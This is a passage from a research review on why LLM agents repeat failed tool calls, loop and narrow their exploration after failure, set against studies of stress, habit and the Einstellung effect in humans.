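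Reducing repetition did not lead to more success. Blocking left the number of solved tasks unchanged, and describing the failure lowered it from ten to eight. In the unit-conversion run described earlier, where the model repeated a bad call until its budget ran out, blocking led it to keep the call and add pieces of the error message as an extra argument. These calls were not exact repeats, and reordering their arguments would not make them match, but the agent was no less stuck. A more basic problem was that 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the harness expected a call.

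The instruction not to repeat gave the highest success rate, 14 of 24 tasks. Its effect on repetition was too uncertain to determine, and Gumaan does not claim to know why it helped.

These runs are also in tension with the headline result. This agent repeated its own mistakes less often with the ordinary failure record than with no record, which looks like the opposite of a negative corrective gain.

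The likely reason is that the failed calls came from different sources. In the first experiment, Gumaan used altered versions of correct calls so that every model would face the same mistakes, and greedy decoding never produced any of these calls before the failure. In the free runs, the failed call was the model's own first choice. Any change to the context, even one that includes the failed call, gives such a model a chance to choose something else. These experiments don't measure the corrective gain for mistakes that models make themselves, which would be useful to know.

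All of these findings come from one preprint by a single author, who ran everything on a laptop. The free runs used one very small model. The split between copying and meaning is still a valuable result because it appears in every model tested and holds under several sensible controls, but there is much less evidence for the ranking of remedies.

### Retrying with the failed attempt in view

Deleting the failed attempt is a common recommendation, and Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives a mathematical argument for it. Yang considers an agent that must get T steps right in a row. On the first attempt, each step fails with probability ε₀. If the attempt fails, it stays in the context and raises the failure probability to ε₁ for every later attempt. The chances of success on the first attempt and on a later one are

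p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T

The chance of succeeding within K attempts is then

P = p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

The first term covers runs in which the first attempt succeeds, and the second covers runs in which it fails but at least one of the remaining K − 1 attempts succeeds.

Yang applied this to figures that Verdent, a coding-agent company, published for its own system. The agent solved 76.1% of a set of real software issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts with the same chance of success would have solved 98.6%. To produce the 17.4-point gap, the chance of success would have to fall from 0.761 on the first attempt to 0.113 on each later one. Assuming eight steps per attempt, Yang calculates that errors per step become 7.1 times as frequent.

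This is weak evidence for contamination. The model has one free quantity, p₁, and Yang sets it using the only number the model is used to explain, so a near-perfect fit was guaranteed. The ratio of 7.1 also depends on the assumed number of steps. It would be 3.7 with one step per attempt and would approach 8 with very many.

Differences in difficulty could produce the same gap. Suppose the agent can never solve 18.8% of the issues, and solves each of the others 93.7% of the time, however often it has already failed. It would then solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, without any contamination. Yang also looked at two agents that started afresh on every attempt and found larger gaps, of 37 and 35 points, which Yang attributes to task difficulty. But if difficulty can produce a gap of 37 points without contamination, it could easily produce one of 17.

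Yang also proves that clearing the context always helps if errors are more frequent in a contaminated context and each retry from a clean one is an independent attempt with the original chance of success. Gumaan's greedy agent doesn't meet the second condition, because its retries from a clean context all come out the same. The two results are consistent, since clearing the context helps only when an agent's attempts vary.

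### Errors that lead to different errors

An experiment that planted errors provides better evidence that past errors do harm. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn but got worse as the task went on. Even the best model in the first test, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

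Sinha and colleagues found that a model's accuracy fell as more of the past answers in its history were wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. They rewrote the history so that a chosen share of those answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The history stayed the same length, which separated this effect from any difficulty with long texts. Each new answer was scored against the previous total, right or wrong, so that an earlier mistake would not make later answers count as wrong.

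Larger models were less affected by length, but they still did worse when their history contained errors. At turn 100, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 were almost perfect when their history was correct, and got steadily worse as it contained more errors.

The models seem to have continued a pattern in which the answers in the text tend to be wrong. This pattern is broader than the copying that Gumaan measured, since the right answer changes every turn and repeating an old total would rarely make sense. The history contained no messages about the errors, so the decline is hard to blame on anything like discouragement.

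The effect probably depends on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models keep a counter that only went up by one, and they kept it accurately at lengths where they failed to keep the running sum.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering did much better. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models in thinking mode were unaffected by their earlier answers, even when all of them were wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in front of them, or that the models may work on each turn afresh because the harness removes the reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

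Showing only the most recent turns helped models without thinking mode. That works for a running sum, where the model needs only the latest total, but an agent fixing a bug may need something it read forty steps ago. Telling models to check their previous answers was less reliable: it helped some of them early on, but the checking used up their context and introduced new mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues also searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20%, 33% and 48% of failures in the respective benchmarks. These estimates are judgements from written annotations, and they can't show that the earlier errors caused the later ones.

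### Loops that do not start with copying

Reasoning models can also get stuck in loops while thinking. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, one model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%.

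Models trained to imitate a larger "teacher" model looped much more than the teacher did. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for its teacher. If it had learned the teacher's behaviour perfectly, the rates would have matched. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a main cause of looping, and they describe two ways these errors can cause it.

A model can get stuck repeating itself when the right step is hard to learn and an easy alternative leads back to where it has already been. Suppose the training examples move forward 70% of the time and start over 30% of the time. If there are five ways forward and the model can't tell which is right, it gives each a probability of 14%. Starting over, at 30%, becomes the most likely single action. A model that always picks the most likely action will then start over every time, even though the training examples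 usually moved forward.

Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on a maze-like task, and it bounced back and forth near the start. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, whereas picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. On an easier version of the maze, the looping almost disappeared.

In the second case, nothing is hard to learn. The model faces five equally good paths and should give each a probability of 0.2, but it gets these probabilities slightly wrong. The errors persist from one visit to the next, so the model keeps returning to the same path. The model can see its earlier choices, but copying them can't fully explain this, because the second-ranked path also tended to stay the same, on 60% of consecutive visits, even though the model never took it and so never wrote it down. When the researchers changed the training examples to slightly favour paths not yet visited,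 the greedy model stopped revisiting paths altogether.

However a loop starts, the self-reinforcement described earlier makes it harder to leave, because the model assigns the repeated text a higher probability with each repetition. In the maze, this happened when just one training example in a thousand was a pure loop.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, reduced looping in every model but did not fix the underlying errors. In one version of the maze, the small model still needed 67 steps on average at a high temperature, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

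Difficulty alone can make a model repeat itself. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest contest problems and 13% of the easiest, without any feedback from an environment that it had failed. An agent on a hard task may likewise repeat an action because it can't identify a better one.

### What is known about large models

In Gumaan's experiments, the effect shrinks as models grow. The gain goes from −23.92 nats in the smallest SmolLM2 model to −13.91 in the largest because the larger model copies less; it responds no better to the error. SmolLM2 is the only family tested at more than one size, and the pattern across families is less consistent. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but Gumaan rejects this estimate because leaving out a single model can move it anywhere from 20 to 79 billion.

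*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper change with size. Models played a game with ten buttons that gave different rewards, and were shown a history in which one button had been pressed up to 100 times. A model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. A model with 27 billion did so only 14% of the time, and its choice became less certain as the repetitions increased. But it still settled early on the best button it had found and left others untried, so a larger model can copy less and still explore narrowly.

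Much larger models still repeat failed actions:

- *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated office software, reports a run in which GLM-5 made the same failing call 137 times in a row without changing anything. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with 27 empty terminal commands.
- *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that Gemini-3-Flash often reissued a call with identical arguments after a failure or an empty result. When it planned one step at a time, it repeated a call in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks. When it planned the full sequence in advance, the figures were 1.9% and 5.9%.
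- In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), models had to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to a page it had already visited in 92% of hard games, and won only 1% of those. This definition of a loop is generous, since backing out of a dead end also counts.

These observations show that capable models still repeat themselves, but they don't explain why. The Wikipedia games suggest that copying is not always the reason. The researchers read 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In nearly every game with a loop, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it had visited the page before, yet it still failed to find another route. This resembles the maze, where going back is easy but the right way forward is hard to identify.

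In the running-sum experiment, thinking protected Qwen3 from its past errors, but the next step in that task was always clear. Thinking may do less for an agent that doesn't know what to try next.

Blocking repeated calls does not remove the tendency to make them. *DeLoop* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with a harness that refused any call the agent had already made and returned the earlier result instead. The model still proposed such a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block. *DeLoop* also found places where an agent had looped and later recovered, and trained the model to prefer the recovering action over the repeated one. This training reduced the share of tasks with a proposed repeat to 13.6%.

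Finding out whether failure records make large models repeat actions, as they do small ones, would require measuring the corrective gain directly. Gumaan estimates that this takes a few hundred passes through a model, which is little compute for anyone who can run a large open model. The measurement would also show whether a larger model repeats itself less because it copies less or because the error message influences it more.

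## Whether failing agents try fewer kinds of action

Several studies show that failing agents repeat themselves, and several show that agents explore little, but neither finding shows that failure makes agents try fewer kinds of action. An agent that repeats a failed call may still try many other things afterwards. One small experiment comes close to testing whether failure narrows exploration, and the narrowing it found seems to have faded by the next step.

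### Failed and successful coding runs

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* compares failed and successful runs step by step. The researchers took 40 runs by each of three programming agents, about ten of them successful, and labelled how each action related to the previous action and to the last result. An action "changed direction" if it did not follow naturally from the one before, for example when an agent ran a search straight after proposing a fix.

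| Agent (successful runs / failed runs) | Repeated the previous action | Changed direction | Made no use of the last result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3% / 11.3% | 26.1% / 16.7% | 0.9% / 6.5% |
| OpenHands | 0.5% / 1.3% | 28.6% / 23.3% | 2.7% / 5.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0% / 7.3% | 19.5% / 21.2% | 21.7% / 27.2% |

All three agents repeated themselves more and ignored more results in failed runs. RepairAgent and OpenHands also changed direction less, which is the closest finding here to a loss of variety, but AutoCodeRover changed direction slightly more.

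These figures describe whole runs, so they cannot show whether an agent became less flexible as it failed. RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 steps, the most its harness allows, and its successful runs averaged 22. The extra repeats may all come from the last 18 steps, which a typical successful run doesn't reach. The samples are also small, and AutoCodeRover's zero seems to be based on only about 40 pairs of steps.

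The mix of actions shifts during any repair. Over all 40 OpenHands runs, exploring and searching made up half of the agent's actions in the first fifth of a run. In the last fifth, 75% of its actions were writing fixes, reproducing the bug or running tests. Most of those runs failed, but a successful programmer would show much the same shift.

Some of the pattern may come from the harness rather than the agent's choices. RepairAgent's harness requires a test after every fix, so it causes part of the alternation between fixes and tests. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding harnesses by their source code, points out that a short run may reflect an efficient search, a small budget or a harness that stops agents early. The record of actions alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

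Mehtiyev and Assunção give an example of an agent that tried few kinds of action from the start. Two agents each spent 32 steps on the same bug in astropy, an astronomy library. The one built on Kimi-K2 began by reading the code, went through a long stretch of failed fixes, and finally passed a test. The one built on GPT-4 made its first edit at step 1 and then alternated between edits and runtime errors for the rest of the run. It did little besides edit and test throughout, so someone who looked only at the second half of its run might wrongly conclude that failure had narrowed its behavior.

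Across the 19 agents, too, those that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to have lower success rates (rank correlation −0.78). Few failures can have accumulated by then. Testing habits were just as fixed. Whatever the size of the change, strong agents spent 35–37% of their steps testing and weak agents spent 12–19%.

An agent may read, edit and test in reasonable proportions while holding on to one wrong idea, and counting kinds of action won't reveal this sort of narrowness. Twelve of the tasks needed only a small change to one file, yet no agent solved any of them. The best agents found the right file in all twelve and edited it in ten. In most cases they treated the symptom, for instance by changing how a value was displayed when the fault was in how the program saved it. On another of the twelve tasks, the agent made the opposite mistake by abandoning the right fix partway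 through.

A drop in success over repeated repairs also doesn't show whether the agent is trying fewer kinds of action. The problems left after each round tend to be the hard ones, as with the coding agent in Yang's analysis, so success would fall even if the agent's approach stayed equally varied.

### Repeated patterns in newer coding agents

In newer models, exact repeats can be rare while looser repetition is common. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* tested two models from 2025 and 2026 on 30 Python bugs without assistance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same call twice in a row only three times, and each time it did something different next. Qwen3-Coder-Plus never made the same call twice in a row.

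A second detector flagged stretches of a run that resembled earlier ones, based on features such as the tool, its arguments, the length of the reasoning and whether an error occurred. It flagged 36 loops for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the agent looped again later in the run after 32 of them. It flagged 19 for Qwen3-Coder-Plus, which looped again after 16. Well over half of the flagged loops recurred in the same form.

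Some of these alerts were false, because a stretch of edits and tests can resemble an earlier one and still be useful work. The researchers read one run with eight alerts and judged six to be justified. The detector also doesn't record whether the agent's actions were more varied before it started failing.

The researchers then added a reminder after each alert for the agent to consider whether its approach was still making progress. Recurrence of the same loop fell from 22 of 36 alerts to 14 of 28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from 12 of 19 to 6 of 17 for Qwen3-Coder-Plus. The number of bugs fixed did not improve, staying at 21 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and falling from 19 to 17 for Qwen3-Coder-Plus.

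A larger experiment with 1,350 runs, including unassisted ones, gave a similar result. Agents changed course substantively after 62–91% of valid alerts about longer detours, depending on the model and the type of help, but overall repair rates stayed near the baseline. Some agents would have changed course without help, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did after its three exact repeats. Even so, if a short reminder can produce a different action, the agent had not run out of things to try, although what it tried next was usually no better.

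Reminders can also hinder an agent. In one task, the testing tool was missing. An unassisted agent installed it, while an agent that had received reminders first wrote a workaround and went back to installing the tool only after more failures.

### Loops on a mechanical puzzle

The puzzle that Zenkri and Brock used has only four movable parts, so it is easier to tell what an agent has left untried. It is a wooden board with two bars that slide and two parts that rotate, and whether each can move depends on the positions of the others. An agent has to work out these dependencies by trial and error, and it has 20 moves to shift a particular part.

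OpenAI's o1 chose the moves for a robot arm working on a puzzle. It had ten trials with colour photographs of the puzzle, ten with photographs that included depth, and ten with an exact written description of each part's position. It solved 80% of the trials in each condition, but reached that level by move 11 with the colour photographs and only by move 15 with the exact description. A simple strategy based on how people solve such puzzles reached 80% by move 9 and eventually solved every trial.

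o1 misread the outcome of about a fifth of its moves when given photographs, compared with 5% when given a written description. Zenkri and Brock suspected that these errors were helping, so they gave GPT-4o a simulated version of the puzzle and, with a set probability, told it the opposite of what its last move had done. They ran 30 trials at each of seven probabilities from 0 to 60%. GPT-4o solved 23% of trials when the reports were accurate and about 66% when 40% of them were false. Its success rate fell again when more of the reports were false.

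Zenkri and Brock's proposed explanation is that false reports break up loops. When a move fails, the puzzle doesn't change, so the agent gets the same description again, with nothing new to prompt a different choice. They counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more moves occurred at least twice in a trial. About 80% of trials had a loop when the reports were accurate, compared with about 59% when 40% of the reports were false. Success rates were lower where more trials contained loops, with a correlation of −0.69.

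That correlation probably overstates how much loops hurt performance. Failed trials last for all 20 moves, so they would contain more loops than successful ones even if looping made no difference. An agent picking among four parts at random would repeat some sequence of three in roughly four out of five trials if it made 20 moves, but in only about one in ten if it solved the puzzle after eight. Comparing the same number of moves from each trial, or comparing each trial with a shuffled copy of itself, would remove this problem.

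The effect of the false reports on success is better established, because the researchers assigned them at random. But the reports also gave the agent false information about its moves, and the experiment did not vary the failure rate while keeping that information accurate. A loop here also doesn't imply a narrow range of actions, since an agent that cycles through three of the four parts is using most of its available actions.

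### Finding another way when a tool fails

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, tested directly whether agents can switch to an alternative. They wrote 830 questions about databases, each answerable in at least two ways using different functions from a library of 4,450. The agent searched the library, read the descriptions it found and wrote code to call the functions. In one condition, all the functions worked. In the other, the harness disabled the first function the agent called to solve the problem and returned a message that the function was unavailable and the agent should try a different one.

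| Model | Correct, all functions working | Correct, first function disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

Every model lost more than a third of its correct answers. Within the Qwen and Llama families, larger models generally answered more questions correctly but handled the failure no better.

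The breakdown of errors suggests that this apparent rigidity mostly reflects trouble finding the right functions. In 53–66% of the failed attempts, the functions the agent needed never appeared in its search results. In another 12–26%, they appeared but the agent never used them. Wang and colleagues also ran a version without searching, in which the agent could see all the functions it needed. With only three functions in view, Qwen 2.5 did almost as well after a failure as without one. As the number in view grew from 3 to 81, Gemini 2.0's wrong answers rose from 211 to 510, and the most common cause became never trying a suitable function that it could see.

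So at least one of these models could abandon a failed option when the alternative was easy to see. The difficulty was finding the alternative among many others. The failure may still have made agents search less widely, for instance by rewording the same query. A third condition could test this by removing the function from the library before the run begins. The agent would then face the same remaining options with no failure in its transcript. If it found the alternative just as rarely, the failure would not be the cause.

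Wang and colleagues also made problems unsolvable by giving agents only functions that could not help. Llama 3.3 often stopped before its turns ran out, while Qwen 2.5 tended to keep going. How long an agent persists without success depends a good deal on the model. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none in the main tests reason at length before acting.

### Agents that are narrow before they fail

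Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on grid maps where it is possible to tell whether exploring was useful at each move. Differences in exploration errors accounted for about 95% of the variation in success between models (using the logarithm of the error rate), and differences in exploitation errors for less than 1%. The test's design explains part of this, since an agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found.

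Poor exploration here looks more like a failure of bookkeeping than a reaction to dead ends. When Park and colleagues gave the agents a running summary of the map and the tasks found so far, exploration errors fell sharply:

| Model | Exploration error rate, without and with summary | Success, without and with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.172 → 0.030 | 52% → 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.297 → 0.053 | 63% → 93% |

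The summary showed the agent where it had been, including the dead ends, and what was left. Without the summary, a model has to reconstruct this from a long list of moves. Giving GPT-4.1 a one-sentence instruction to prioritize exploration also lowered its exploration errors and raised its success rate.

Agents may also narrow their exploration while they are succeeding. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every map, and they explored about equally for the first half of a run. In the second half, Gemini kept visiting new cells, while Claude went straight to known places. In one case, Claude avoided new cells even though a route through them was no longer than the one it took. If Claude had failed on these maps, the same drop in exploration could have been mistaken for an effect of failure.

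An agent's prior beliefs about a task also affect how it explores. When Park and colleagues replaced the tasks' random names with steps in cooking pasta, GPT-4.1 made fewer exploration errors (0.177, down from 0.284), presumably because it could guess what to look for. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made more (0.241, up from 0.181), but became better at completing the tasks it had already found.

Results on simpler tasks are similar. In a bandit task, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards and learns about an option only by trying it. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Harris and Slivkins in which leading models did worse on such tasks than simple linear regression. In the button game that Schmied and colleagues used, which is also a bandit task, the larger model narrowed its choices after a reward. This greedy choice can occur without any failure, and it leaves an agent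 with few known alternatives when its favourite option stops giving rewards.

Rule-switching tests, such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, have a related difficulty. They let a participant succeed with one rule and then change it without warning. A model that sticks to the old rule may be copying the earlier successes in its transcript, so the test measures the influence of earlier success as well as the response to failure. In Ye's version with interchangeable tools, GPT-5.5 could switch when told to, but by default it mostly didn't.

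Training can narrow a model's behavior before a run begins, as with the template collapse in the *RAGEN-2* experiments. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* finds that agents' working habits remain recognizable across software projects and programming languages.

### Growing predictability before a loop

Duan, Shieh and colleagues studied agents that work through a command line in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, an informal online note. They used token log-probabilities to measure how predictable each action was. In runs that ended in a loop, the entropy of the actions began to fall below its level in other runs tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition started.

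The note proposes using this as an alarm. A program compares the entropy of the agent's latest actions with values from runs without loops, using a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be lower than those in the other. A clear difference means a loop may be coming.

Narrowed exploration would produce a gradual decline in token entropy, but so could several other things. Token entropy can fall while the kinds of action stay as varied as before, for instance when an agent keeps typing the same file paths, and self-reinforcing repetition predicts this. The start of a loop also depends on how strictly one defines it. If near-identical commands don't count, the "warning period" may already be a loop of such commands. The decline is also measured relative to the start of the loop, not the number of failures so far, so it could come from an agent growing more predictable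 through a long series of routine steps that all work.

Duan and colleagues tried two ways of preventing loops. One raised the temperature, and the other replaced the agent's history with a summary:

| Model | Loop rate, no intervention | Adjusted temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

The temperature change reduced loops more than summaries did, although the note reports that summaries hurt the accuracy of strong models less. A summary removes text that the model could copy, but it may also remove most of the reminders that the agent has been failing. The modest reduction in loops from summaries is therefore equally consistent with plain looping and with the stress analogy.

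### Changing a single result

To test whether failure causes narrowing, an experimenter has to make an action fail and change nothing else. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, using a simulated customer-service job at an online shop. The agent could call any of 16 tools or reply to the customer, which made 17 kinds of action.

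A program replayed the correct actions for a task up to a point where the agent looks up an order. It then made two copies of the transcript, one in which the lookup returned the order and one in which it returned the shop's own error message. The researchers gave each copy to Qwen3-8B and calculated the probability it assigned to each of the 17 actions as its next step. They took the entropy of these probabilities, which can be at most ln 17, or 2.83 nats.

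Even when the lookup worked, the median entropy over 53 tasks was about 0.005 nats, so the model gave roughly 99.9% of the probability to a single action. In 31 of the tasks, the entropy was already below 0.01 nats and had almost no room to fall. The failed lookup pushed it below 0.01 nats in 15 of the other 22. So a single failure could make the model even more certain of its next choice, with the task and all earlier steps held fixed.

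The model's certainty was mostly about checking the shop's records again. The failure raised the probability of re-reading those records on all 18 tasks where it had room to change. Over the following steps, the failure changed the model's top choice 28 times, and 14 of those changes were to looking up the same order again.

Retrying a lookup that has failed once is sensible, because lookups sometimes fail by chance and the agent still needs the information. Even a perfectly flexible agent would therefore narrow its choices at that point. The same narrowing would be stronger evidence of inflexibility if the lookup had already failed five times.

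Xu and colleagues also tested results that were wrong but showed no sign of it, by changing the order's status to another valid value. This sometimes had the opposite effect, and in two tasks entropy rose from almost nothing to more than 0.5 nats. The false status changed the model's top choice in 15 cases. The new choice was never to check the records, and in 9 cases it was an action that would alter them. Unlike open failures, these misleading results did not consistently make the agent more likely to try again.

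The effect on entropy didn't last. At each later step, the median difference between the two copies was at most 0.0011 nats. This measure is insensitive because most choices were nearly certain to begin with. Other effects did persist. One step after the failed lookup, the tasks in which re-reading had become more likely outnumbered those in which it had become less likely by 13. The difference was 12 tasks after two steps and 2 after three.

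Replaying the correct actions keeps the two copies comparable, but the agent never acts on its own reaction to the failure, so any repeated retries and refusals that would have followed are missing. Two steps after the lookup, the correct action was no longer the model's first choice in a third to a half of tasks, even when nothing had failed. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of failure, planted only once in each transcript.

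The entropy here also describes one choice at a time. An experiment has to follow the agent's actions over several steps to show narrowed exploration.

### What remains unmeasured

None of these studies counts how many kinds of action an agent tries before and after its own failures and compares those counts with the same steps in its successful runs on the same task. The data for this should be easy to collect. In *ScienceIDE*, 28% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure in the first three attempts. Twenty or thirty attempts for each of these pairs would provide the successful and failed runs to compare.

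Such a comparison would have to account for runs that end early. In the same tests, a Qwen model used up its budget on 37% of attempts and spent an average of 48.5 minutes on each failure, while Claude Haiku never ran out of budget and averaged 7.7 minutes per failure. If researchers average the variety of actions at step 40, the average includes only runs that got that far. Agents that stop when they have nothing new to try drop out of the average, while agents that keep looping stay in, so variety could appear to fall even if no agent's behavior had changed. Following each run separately avoids this problem.

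Researchers could also vary the number of failures in the planted-failure experiment. The transcripts might contain zero, one, two, four or eight failed actions, padded to equal length with successful or neutral steps. The agent would then act freely for ten steps. If its action entropy fell as the number of failures rose, and the extra steps alone had no such effect, failure would be the cause of the narrowing.

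An experimenter can plant eight copies of the same failed call in the transcript, or eight different calls that fail in different ways. Both transcripts contain the same number of failures, but the repeated call gives the model a strong pattern to copy. Comparing the two would show whether an agent tries fewer kinds of action because it has failed often or because its transcript has become repetitive.

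## Stress, frustration and rigid behaviour in humans and animals

Failure is only one of several causes of rigid behaviour in people and animals too. Psychologists have produced it by putting people under stress, by giving rats unsolvable problems, and by having calm people practise one method for too long. When an animal's usual action stops working, it often tries more things, at least for a while.

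These experiments measured different kinds of narrowing. A person can use less of the available information and still try many actions, or notice all of it and keep repeating one action.

### Arousal and the range of cues

Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues a person or animal uses. A cue is any piece of information that could guide behaviour. Central cues are needed for the task right away, while peripheral cues matter only occasionally or only in part. As arousal rises, the person or animal stops using peripheral cues but continues to use central ones.

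Easterbrook reviewed about 60 earlier studies, whose subjects included hungry rats, typists and telegraph operators. In one type of study, people followed a moving target while watching for signals elsewhere. When they were highly aroused, they got better at following the target and worse at noticing the signals. Easterbrook concluded that arousal changes how people distribute their attention but not the total amount. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since the gain on one task may not equal the loss on the other.

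The hypothesis explains why arousal sometimes helps performance and sometimes hurts it. When an operator watches ten dials and only three matter, some arousal helps if it makes the operator ignore the other seven. With more arousal, the operator also begins to miss one of the three that matter, and performance falls.

This prediction is testable only if researchers decide in advance which cues are peripheral. If they label a cue peripheral because people missed it, no result could count against the hypothesis. Easterbrook's suggested measure partly avoids this problem. Skilled typists read a little ahead of what they are typing, and that distance should shrink if arousal narrows the range of cues they use.

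### Stress and habit

An action can be goal-directed, meaning that a person does it for its result, or habitual, meaning that a situation triggers it whatever the result. The two look the same until the result loses its value. Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, used this difference to test whether stress makes people act from habit:

1. Participants in the stress group held one hand in ice water for up to three minutes while a stranger watched and a camera recorded them. The others used warm water, with no stranger or camera.
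2. Twenty minutes later, when the stress hormone cortisol was near its peak, everyone learned to choose between pairs of symbols. With one pair, the better symbol delivered a sip of chocolate milk half the time and the other symbol never did. Another pair worked the same way with orange juice.
3. Each participant ate either chocolate pudding or oranges until they wanted no more.
4. They chose between the same symbols again, but neither reward ever came.

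People who choose actions for their results should lose interest in the symbol for orange juice once they are full of oranges. The experimenters withheld both drinks in the last step, so participants had to rely on what they had already learned.

Schwabe and Wolf analysed 60 people. In the first 15 trials with each pair, the unstressed participants favoured the symbol for the food they still wanted and avoided the symbol for the other, while the stressed participants favoured both symbols. Both groups had learned at the same rate to choose the better symbols, but only 28% of the stressed participants could say afterwards which symbol gave which drink, compared with 58% of the unstressed participants.

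Goal-directed learning is thought to depend on the prefrontal cortex, which has many receptors for stress hormones. On this account, stress impairs the region and control shifts to habits. *Simultaneous Glucocorticoid and Noradrenergic Activity Disrupts the Neural Basis of Goal-Directed Action* (Schwabe, Tegenthoff and colleagues, 2012) attributes the shift to cortisol-like hormones and noradrenaline acting together. A later review, *Stress and multiple memory systems* (Schwabe and Wolf, 2013), argues that the shift is generally useful, though it may harm vulnerable people.

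The last step of the experiment also shows how people react when an action is no longer rewarded. After the first 15 trials, the unstressed participants chose between the two symbols at random, which made sense because both now gave only peppermint tea, equally often. The stressed participants still favoured the old symbols in trials 31 to 45. Schwabe and Wolf point out that this could reflect a stronger habit or slower learning that the reward had gone.

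The main result has not held up well. In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) repeated this experiment and a follow-up in which the stress came after the meal. They preregistered their plans, used larger groups and had Schwabe's help matching the procedure.

| | Schwabe and Wolf | Smeets and colleagues, stress before learning | Smeets and colleagues, stress after the meal |
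|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Average hunger before and after the meal (out of 100) | 64 → 35 | 57 → 8 | 60 → 12 |
| Did unstressed people favour the food they still wanted? | Yes | No | No |
| Did stress make choices more habitual? | Yes | No | No |

A statistical comparison favoured models without the stress effect by factors of 37 and about 156. This is weaker evidence against the original claim than these factors suggest, because an experiment can show that stress turns goal-directed people into habitual ones only if its unstressed participants are goal-directed. In this experiment, neither group distinguished between the two foods.

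The meal is one likely reason. In the first replication, it left people much less hungry in general, and they afterwards rated the two drinks about equally pleasant. Someone who no longer cares which drink they get has no reason to prefer either symbol. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *The evaluation of devaluation* that when devaluation fails in this way, goal-directed actions can look like habits. Failed devaluation can't be the full explanation, though, because in the second replication people did like the devalued drink less and still didn't avoid its symbol.

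Other experiments have found that stress pushes only some people towards habit, such as those with poor working memory or a strong cortisol response. The effect may therefore depend on the person and the conditions, and should not be assumed to be general.

Repeating a harmful action under stress can also be goal-directed rather than habitual. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* proposes that distress makes a drug more valuable to the person taking it, so they take it again for its effect. On this account, a person can persist while remaining fully sensitive to what the action achieves.

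### Rigidity after success

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins described a kind of rigidity that can arise without stress or failure. His participants had to measure out an amount of water using three unmarked jars. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) gives an example in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice.

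The same method, B − A − 2C, solves a whole series of practice problems. Luchins then mixed in problems with a shorter solution:

| Type of problem | Jars A, B and C | Target | Long method (B − A − 2C) | Short method (A − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | 18, wrong |
| Critical | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Extinction | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42, wrong | 25 |

Many people keep using the long method on critical problems, and some fail the extinction problem, even though solving it takes only one subtraction. Luchins called this *Einstellung*, or mental set.

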